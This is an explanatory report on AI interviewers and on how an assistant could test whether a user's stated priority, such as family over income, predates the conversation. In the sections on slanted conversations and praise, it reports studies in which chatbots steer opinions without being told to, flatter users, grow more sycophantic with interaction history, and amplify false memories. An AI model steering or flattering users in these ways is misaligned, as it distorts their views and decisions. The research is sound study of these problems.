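A survey agency can decide what counts as furniture, but only the user can decide what it means for family to "count for more". If the assistant explains that it means accepting a lower salary to stay, it replaces the question with a narrower one. It would do better to let the user explain the phrase. The user might say, "I took it to mean whether I'd give up the raise for our Sunday lunches," and the assistant could keep to that meaning when it rewords the question later.

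### How AI interviewers behave

Researchers who build AI interviewers usually put rules like these in the model's instructions. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) treat asking non-directive follow-up questions as the most important principle. Sociologists who read their AI's transcripts judged the interviews comparable to those an average human expert could have conducted by text chat.

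Models seem well able to handle the simplest probes. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that they can repeat a question on request and ask again when an answer is ambiguous. If someone says "Liberal" when the options are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal", the AI can ask which one they mean. Research on the quality of follow-ups that models write themselves is inconclusive.

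Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview, with either a person or an AI, about times they had needed help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer had the same guide and instructions, including one to avoid leading questions. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65 per cent more text. The researchers measured the length, detail and relevance of the answers, but not whether either kind of interviewer asked leading questions. Extra questions are useful to a researcher who wants detail, but each one also risks influencing the user when an assistant is trying not to.

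In a larger study, respondents rated how neutral their interviewer was. For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had AI models interview people in Germany about migration, with instructions to take no position and to follow up without steering. The researchers registered in advance that they would consider the method successful if people rated the interviewer above the midpoint on qualities such as impartiality. Ratings from the 571 people in the final analysis met that standard.

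However, people may not notice when a question steers them. Everyone in the study also talked to the AI before filling in the standard survey on migration, so the study had no comparison group to show whether the interview changed their opinions. Neutral behaviour also may not carry over from one model to the next. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions with the newly released GPT-5, it strayed from the topic and asked too many follow-ups, so they went back to GPT-4o.

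*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) measured leading questions more directly. SparkMe is an AI interviewer that simulates how a conversation might continue before choosing where to take it. It interviewed 35 people about AI in their work, and a rival system, MimiTalk, interviewed another 35. A separate language model scored the questions for whether they steered people by adding new content, presupposing something or judging an answer. On a three-point scale, where 3 was the most neutral, SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97. Only five questions got the lowest score.

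Those averages may hide mild steering. The original scale had five points, and the researchers merged the top three because their definitions were so similar. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's own assumptions. SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experts said SparkMe's questions were sometimes wordy or heavily framed, but they rated it much higher than MimiTalk for building on what people had said (4.00 against 2.95).

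There may be a trade-off between following up on an answer and not leading the user, because an interviewer usually has to describe the answer to build on it, and the description can slant it. If a user says they would miss their parents, "What would you miss?" stays close to their words, but "How do you weigh that loss against your career?" describes missing someone as a loss and a job as a career.

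### When the chatbot says what the user meant

An assistant that asks open questions has to turn the answers into priorities. An experiment by Barari and colleagues suggests that asking users to confirm those priorities is a weak safeguard against mistakes. The researchers surveyed 1,800 Americans through a chat interface in July 2024. In one of three groups, the chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and then asked the person to confirm it, for example whether they had meant the cost of living.

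People nearly always accepted the category the chatbot proposed for their view of the economy, and human coders nearly always agreed with it. People also accepted 96 per cent of the categories it proposed for the reason behind that view, but the coders agreed with only 67 per cent of those they checked. For people's preferred news source, the figures were 93 and 61 per cent.

Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the readiness to say yes that also affects ordinary surveys. Some of the difference could instead arise because respondents know what they meant and coders have to guess. But the coders put between 10 and 40 per cent of answers under "None of the above", depending on the question, while respondents chose that option less than 5 per cent of the time. Many people seem to have accepted a category when none fitted.

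The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but users wouldn't be any better at catching those that remain. So if a user accepts the assistant's summary that family comes before income, that is weak evidence that they hold this priority in general. The assistant could instead quote the user's own words, such as "I can't leave Mum right now", and ask, "What does that mean for this decision?"

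Some people do object when a chatbot misses an important point. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2025), Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues tested three chatbot interviewers with 399 people. One summarised the conversation and asked whether the summary was right. A participant complained that the chatbot had missed one of their most important points even after they had prompted it twice.

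### Does a slanted conversation change people's answers?

The ideal experiment would randomly vary the slant of an AI's questions about values and keep everything else the same. The closest recent experiment varied the AI's stance. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their views without an AI. Afterwards everyone answered the question again.

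| What the researchers told the AI | Shift in answers, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| No stance given | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The researchers hadn't told the AI to persuade anyone. Even without a stance, it shifted people's views about as far as it did when told to maintain that feminism had gone too far. The control group's answers changed very little, so talking about the subject was not enough to change people's minds.

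This is good evidence that a model with no assigned opinion isn't automatically neutral. It is weaker evidence against a chatbot that follows interviewing rules, because this one didn't follow any. Even with no assigned opinion, it brought up new facts or examples in 73 per cent of conversations and recast people's points in nearly all of them. Frantzi and colleagues also looked for questions that presupposed a premise, and found them more often when the AI argued that feminism had gone too far than when it argued the opposite. But they didn't randomly assign these questions, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift the questions caused.

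The earlier study *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) did compare ways of asking misleading questions, though about events rather than opinions. The questions produced false memories in 21.6 per cent of responses when asked in a survey, 26.8 per cent when asked by a chatbot with a fixed script, and 36.4 per cent when asked by a generative chatbot. One possible reason for the generative chatbot's higher rate is that it responded to people's answers immediately and reinforced them.

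That result matters here because whether a user already endorsed a value is partly a fact about their past. Suppose the assistant asks, "When did you first realise that family comes before money for you?" The question presupposes that such a moment happened. A user who had never ranked the two might recall a conversation with their sister that roughly fits, and come to remember it as the day they decided.

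Even follow-ups with no obvious slant may change what people say next. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which an AI asked people to explain their views on immigration and tariffs. They gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than a control group, wrote more than twice as much, and gave more polarised answers to later questions. Geiecke and Jaravel suggest that follow-ups may help people refine and clarify their thoughts, and count this as a possible advantage of AI interviews. It could well help someone choosing a job, but an assistant that wants to know what the user thought beforehand should ask about that before asking such follow-ups.

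### Tools that turn political answers into advice

Voting advice applications have asked people about their values automatically for years. Users respond to a list of political statements, and the tool compares their answers with the parties' positions. Like the user with the job offer, people use these tools to help them make a decision, so they have a reason to answer carefully.

Wording affects them anyway. In *Positive vs. Negative* (2016), Holleman, Kamoen and three colleagues report a field experiment with 31,112 users of one such tool during Dutch municipal elections. Different users saw positive or negative versions of 16 of the tool's 30 statements. Answers changed when the two versions used opposite words, such as "allow" and "forbid", but not when the negative version only added "not". The effects held especially for less politically sophisticated users. Since the tool bases its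 advice on the answers, changing a verb could in principle change which party ranks first.

Many users also have trouble understanding the statements. Kamoen and Christine Liebrecht have tested chatbot versions that can explain a term or give background when the user asks. Their article *I Need a CAVAA* (2022) examines how these chatbots affect users' political knowledge and how much users like them. The explanations might also shift people's answers, even when they are accurate, since explaining what a tax pays for gives people a reason to support it.

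### Does the paraphrase ask the same thing?

In the Dutch experiment, people wrote both versions of each statement in advance. A language model can write a new version for every user, and any of these versions may accidentally change the question's meaning.

*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewing platform that lets researchers choose whether to ask the main questions exactly as written or have a model reword them to fit the conversation. A reworded question may include something the person said earlier. For example, someone who has mentioned using AI for writing might be asked which writing tasks they use it for. This makes the interview smoother but would spoil a wording check. An assistant might ask, "You said your family means a lot to you. Should income count for more than being near them?" That would remind the user of their first answer just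 as the assistant is trying to find out whether they would give it again.

A developer can check whether two versions are equivalent in several ways:

- *Compare what the answers imply.* Turn a yes to each question into a statement, and look for a user who could accept one and reject the other. "Should being near your family count for more than income?" and "Is being near your family worth a lower salary?" fail this test, because someone who puts income first might still give up a little of it. Another language model could run the test on thousands of pairs. A score for how similar two sentences look would be less useful, since swapping "family" and "income" reverses the meaning without changing a single word.
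- *Ask people what the question means.* Test users can restate each version in their own words, or say what a yes would commit them to. This can catch differences that logic misses, such as "count for more" sounding like a moral judgment in one version and a budget in another.
- *Compare answers across many users.* If each user sees one version at random, the results form a split ballot. When opinion is evenly divided, it takes about 1,570 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

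When two versions of a question get different answers, the versions may be asking different things, or they may mean the same thing but affect people differently, as "forbid" and "not allow" do. A wording check relies on the second kind of difference. If a rewording never changed anyone's answer, everyone would pass, and passing would reveal nothing about the user. So the developer needs versions that people understand in the same way but that still pull uncommitted users in different directions, and there may not be many of these.

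A split ballot can't test a paraphrase that only one user will see. If 5 per cent of a model's paraphrases change the meaning, and the errors are independent, a user who gets three paraphrases has a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting at least one that changes the meaning. Some users with a real commitment would change their answer only because the question's meaning had changed. It would be safer to write a small set of versions in advance, test them, and have the assistant use them word for word, so that the model writes only the follow-ups. Gårdhus and colleagues' platform can already assign people to different wordings automatically.

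### Praise between the questions

An assistant can ask two tested questions and still spoil the check with what it says between them. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the user says that family comes first, and the assistant replies, "That's a lovely way to see it. Should income count for more than being near your family?" To say yes, the user would have to take back a view the assistant has just praised.

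Chatbot interviewers sometimes agree with or praise what a user says. One of Cuevas and colleagues' chatbots told a participant "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias" and went straight on to its next question. Acknowledging an answer is part of what designers mean by active listening, but the researchers noticed that the chatbots often expressed opinions as they did it. One of the SparkMe questions that scored lowest for neutrality began "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences with several AI platforms." In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o praised people's insights in at least 94 per cent of conversations, whatever its stance.

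The effect of the praise is less clear. Frantzi and colleagues judged whether each whole conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the AI reinforced the person's opinion and avoided really challenging it. They detected no link between sycophancy and how far people's opinions moved. But 98 per cent of conversations with the stance-free AI were sycophantic, which left very few others for comparison, and the researchers had not assigned sycophancy at random. People felt that a sycophantic AI agreed with them more, and they found it more persuasive. So a user's impression that the assistant was fair and understanding is weak evidence of whether it influenced them.

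In a wording check, the greater danger is that praise makes users less willing to change their answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Participants considered a conflict with someone else and got an AI response that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the sycophantic response rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less inclined to repair the relationship. Judging who was right in a quarrel differs from ranking family against income, but in both cases approval could make people surer of a position they had only just taken.

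The problem may get worse as an assistant gets to know a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in tests covering political views and personal advice, models were often more sycophantic when they had a record of earlier interactions with the user. An assistant that remembers years of warm messages about the user's parents might therefore be more likely to praise the user for putting family first.

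The models in several of these studies are now old, and GPT-4o has been retired, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. Human interviewers acknowledge an answer with something like "Thank you", whatever the answer, and move on. An assistant could do the same, or say nothing between the two questions. Instructing it to be neutral is not enough, since the German interviewers' instructions stopped working well when the model changed. The developer would also have to read a sample of conversations, including some in which users put income first, and check whether the assistant sounded as pleased with those answers as with others.

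## How could an assistant run the check, and how could the check itself be tested?

A wording check for a single user is still only an idea, but similar proposals exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers test the people whose ratings they use to train language models by repeating items across sessions, varying the wording and randomising the order. In one set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 17 per cent of the pairs of requests with the same meaning.

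Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to pass such tests. But a preference can be genuine and a minute old, so an assistant would also need evidence of what the user thought earlier. A developer could build the check in five steps:

1. Write several wording variants, test them on many users with a split ballot, and keep those that barely shift the answers.
2. Randomly choose which variant each user sees first, and offer "I haven't thought about this" as an answer.
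3. Ask whether the user already held the view, and since when.
4. Ask another variant in a later session.
5. Compare the answers with what the user said or did before any assistant raised the subject.

### Choosing the variants

Suppose the developer drops any variant that changes the share of users choosing family by more than 5 percentage points. If users are evenly divided and two versions really get the same answers, the developer needs about 1,700 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points.

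A large gap would be a problem because some committed users would probably fail the check. But a gap can also be small because changes in opposite directions offset each other, so the split ballot can't show whether the remaining wordings distinguish old commitments from new ones.

The yes-or-no versions might not survive, because some people would agree with whichever priority the question named. The developer might be left with two balanced questions:

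- "Which should count for more in this decision, being near your family or income?"
- "Which should you give more weight in this decision, income or being near your family?"

Both would also offer "about equally" and "I haven't thought about this".

### The job move in two sessions

When the user mentions the job offer, the assistant asks one of the two questions before discussion of rent or salary can bring money to mind. Choosing the question at random prevents a single wording from nudging every user in the same direction.

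Adding the answer "I haven't thought about this" gives an undecided user an easy way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the answers dramatically. "I don't know" would be the wrong wording here, because a user may know immediately what they would choose without having considered the question before. Some users who have a view will choose the new answer to avoid an awkward question, so choosing it doesn't prove that a user had no view.

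Suppose the user chooses family. The assistant says "Thank you" and asks, "Had you settled this before today, or are you working it out now?" The user says they settled it two years ago, when they turned down a similar job.

That answer may be sincere but wrong. *Misremembering Motives* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Plumb of the 1980 US presidential election, in which only 40 per cent of voters correctly recalled when they had chosen their candidate. Of those who said they had known all along whom they would choose, 13 per cent had consistently named that candidate in earlier surveys. *From Primary to Presidency*, a study of 602 Americans during the 2016 election, suggests one reason. People who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, and were largely unaware of doing so.

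The assistant should therefore ask about a particular occasion, which someone might be able to check, rather than rely on the date alone. Even a vivid story can be impossible. Murphy and colleagues mention a man who said that a terrorist attack at a Manchester concert had influenced his vote to leave the European Union, although the attack happened almost a year after the vote.

The assistant asks the other question a few weeks later, in a new chat where the first answer isn't visible. By then a new view may have faded, so a matching answer would be more informative. But the employer may want a decision by Friday, and once the user has accepted or refused the job, they have a reason to describe their priorities in a way that fits what they did. For an urgent decision, the assistant could ask again after a day or two, or skip this step and treat the answer as provisional.

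### Looking for earlier evidence

With the user's permission, the assistant could look for records such as a message to a friend about the job they turned down, or a conversation they had with the assistant about it at the time. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the assistant should be cautious about what it infers from such records.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) developed VAPT, a set of methods for studying how people judge an AI's picture of their values. They had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. A language model then read the chats and predicted how each person would answer a 57-item values survey.

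The model's score for a value matched the person's own exactly 30 per cent of the time, and was within one point on a six-point scale 64 per cent of the time. Two scores picked at random would be that close 44 per cent of the time. When participants compared a chart of their survey answers with a chart of the model's predictions, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better.

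Some of the errors came from treating silence on a topic as evidence. One man had given national security a 5, but he had never mentioned it to Day, so the model gave it a 2. The model's explanation, written in his voice, was that he didn't really think about the subject. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the explanation may have led him to abandon his own answer. An assistant should therefore avoid showing a user its inferences until the user has answered.

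What users said in old chats can be prompted too. Day told one participant that they had "lost touch with [their] own preferences". If that person later said the same thing, the idea might have come from Day. The best records are those in which the user brought up the subject.

The other study tested whether a long interview can reveal how someone would decide. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour about their priorities, fears and relationships. The participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their answers:

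| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The study was small, but its results rule out an improvement of more than about three points over knowing nothing. For 85 per cent of the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In a separate audit, the AI saw only the interviews and the questions. It found relevant passages in about half of the 782 cases, but only nine cases had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question. When there was relevant evidence, the option it favoured was the person's answer 35 per cent of the time, while the most common answer would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

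"My family means everything to me" in an old chat is weak evidence of whether the user would give up a raise to stay near them. "I turned the job down because of Mum" is much better evidence, since it reports what the user did when facing a similar choice. Su and colleagues likewise recommend asking about past behaviour in situations that resemble the decision.

Their dilemmas also included five pairs that presented the same trade-off in two ways. Participants took the same side on only 33 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 29 per cent if they had picked options at random. Some pairs changed more than the wording, for example by turning a choice into a rating. People may therefore not see two questions as equivalent even when the person who wrote them does.

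The assistant's reading of the records needs checking too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares asking a model for the most a user would pay for an item with asking it how much a price would have to change to make two offers equally attractive to the user. An assistant's conclusion about family and income could likewise depend on how the developer words its instructions. A separate model could read the records without seeing the user's answers and quote the passage behind each conclusion.

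### Testing the check

To test whether the check works, researchers need to establish people's earlier commitments without asking about them, which they could do using people's own writing. They might recruit 800 adults willing to share several years of emails, journals or posts, and look for passages in which someone put one consideration above another in a real decision. Half the participants would answer questions about a priority in their own writing. The other half would answer questions about something new to them, such as whether privacy or convenience should matter more when deciding whether to join an invented scheme for collecting neighbours' parcels.

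A baseline survey would be easier, but it would spoil the test, because the researchers would count any view the survey had created as a prior endorsement. A separate experiment could use the survey to measure how much asking once affects the result. Researchers would survey a random half of a new group, then see whether those people later passed more often than the rest.

The test should be blind, meaning that the people who read the old writing don't see the participants' answers and the assistant doesn't know which questions are about documented priorities. Su and colleagues' audits show how knowing the outcome can bias an auditor. When the auditor knew how each case had turned out, it found relevant evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions and only 15 per cent of wrong ones. When it didn't know, predictions with relevant evidence were about as accurate as those without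 it, at 43 and 41 per cent. Participants should also hand over their whole archive well before the check, because choosing the passages themselves would remind them of what they had written.

The researchers should report how often each group passes. Suppose that 80 per cent of people pass on documented priorities, and that the probability of prior endorsement before the check is 0.40. What a pass or a failure means then depends on the other group:

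| Share who pass on new issues | Probability of prior endorsement after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the check is useless even though most committed people pass it.

Half of each group should get the same wording every time, to test whether rewording a question shows anything that repeating it doesn't. With 200 people in each of the four resulting groups, pass rates of 80 and 60 per cent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of about 11 to 29 percentage points.

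A clear difference might only reflect familiarity, because people usually write about things that are familiar and important to them, and an invented parcel scheme is neither. Researchers could therefore also ask about family and income among people whose archives don't mention that choice. Some of them will have had a view they never wrote down, which would make the check look less effective than it is. Among people who did write about the choice, some will have changed their minds since. Someone who once put family first but now chooses income every time is giving steady answers that don't match the record, so researchers should count such cases separately.

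### Burden, privacy and consent

In the job move example, the check adds at least three questions over several weeks, when the user wanted help with a decision. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a few items to limit the burden. A few items can be enough to estimate the quality of a large dataset, but testing other users wouldn't show whether this user had already put family first. An assistant could save the check for major decisions, or for priorities it wants to remember for later conversations.

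Looking for earlier evidence is more intrusive. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. One said that Day had seemed like a person but "was taking notes" in the background. The user's messages may also contain private details about their mother's health or their sister's finances, and neither relative agreed to a search. Asking the user to paste in one relevant message would expose less than searching their inbox, although they might choose a message that supports what they have just said.

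Randomly assigning the wording is also an experiment on the user. Users might reasonably object to a hidden test of whether they mean what they say, especially if the result goes into a permanent profile. They should be able to refuse without losing the assistant's help, even though the experiment is arguably harmless, since the assistant has to use some wording and both versions have passed the same tests.

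However, telling users about the check can change their answers. Someone who reads "I'm going to ask you this again to see if you're consistent" will probably try to remember what they said. A general notice at sign-up might have less effect. It could explain that the assistant sometimes asks about the same thing in different ways, perhaps weeks apart, because wording can influence answers. The validation study could measure the effect of telling users by reminding a random half of its participants just before the second question. If many more of the reminded participants passed the check on new issues, the developer would have to choose between a clear warning and a useful check, and should choose the warning.

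### Showing the user both answers

If the user chooses family in one version and income in the other, the assistant could say, "You chose family the first time and income the second. Do you stand behind either answer, or do both matter?" This takes one extra question, involves no hidden test, and lets the user explain a misunderstanding.

Economists have used a similar method. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked about 600 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They then showed the students where their answers to the same choice had changed with its framing, and let them revise those answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. When people's choices between gambles broke those rules, many revised the choices to follow them.

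A user may also feel pressure to revise their answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach as involving some "education" or "preaching". An assistant that calls two answers inconsistent implies that one should change. Few people changed their ratings of ground beef when McKenzie and colleagues showed them both descriptions, so the pressure probably varies by situation. The assistant should make it equally easy to keep both answers, choose one or reject both.

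The user is making this choice now, so the assistant still doesn't know whether they put family first last month. If it keeps a record, it could write "chose family over income for this job after seeing both answers", add the date, and let the user edit the entry.

A little evidence suggests that people do correct such records. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, a bachelor's thesis (Kastelein, 2023), 15 people answered a chatbot's questions about health habits and then saw a profile of their values. On average, each person changed about five entries. In four parallel studies with other interfaces or question formats, the average ranged from about one to five. The groups were tiny, and each included the four researchers who ran the other studies, so the averages are weak evidence of which format was most accurate.
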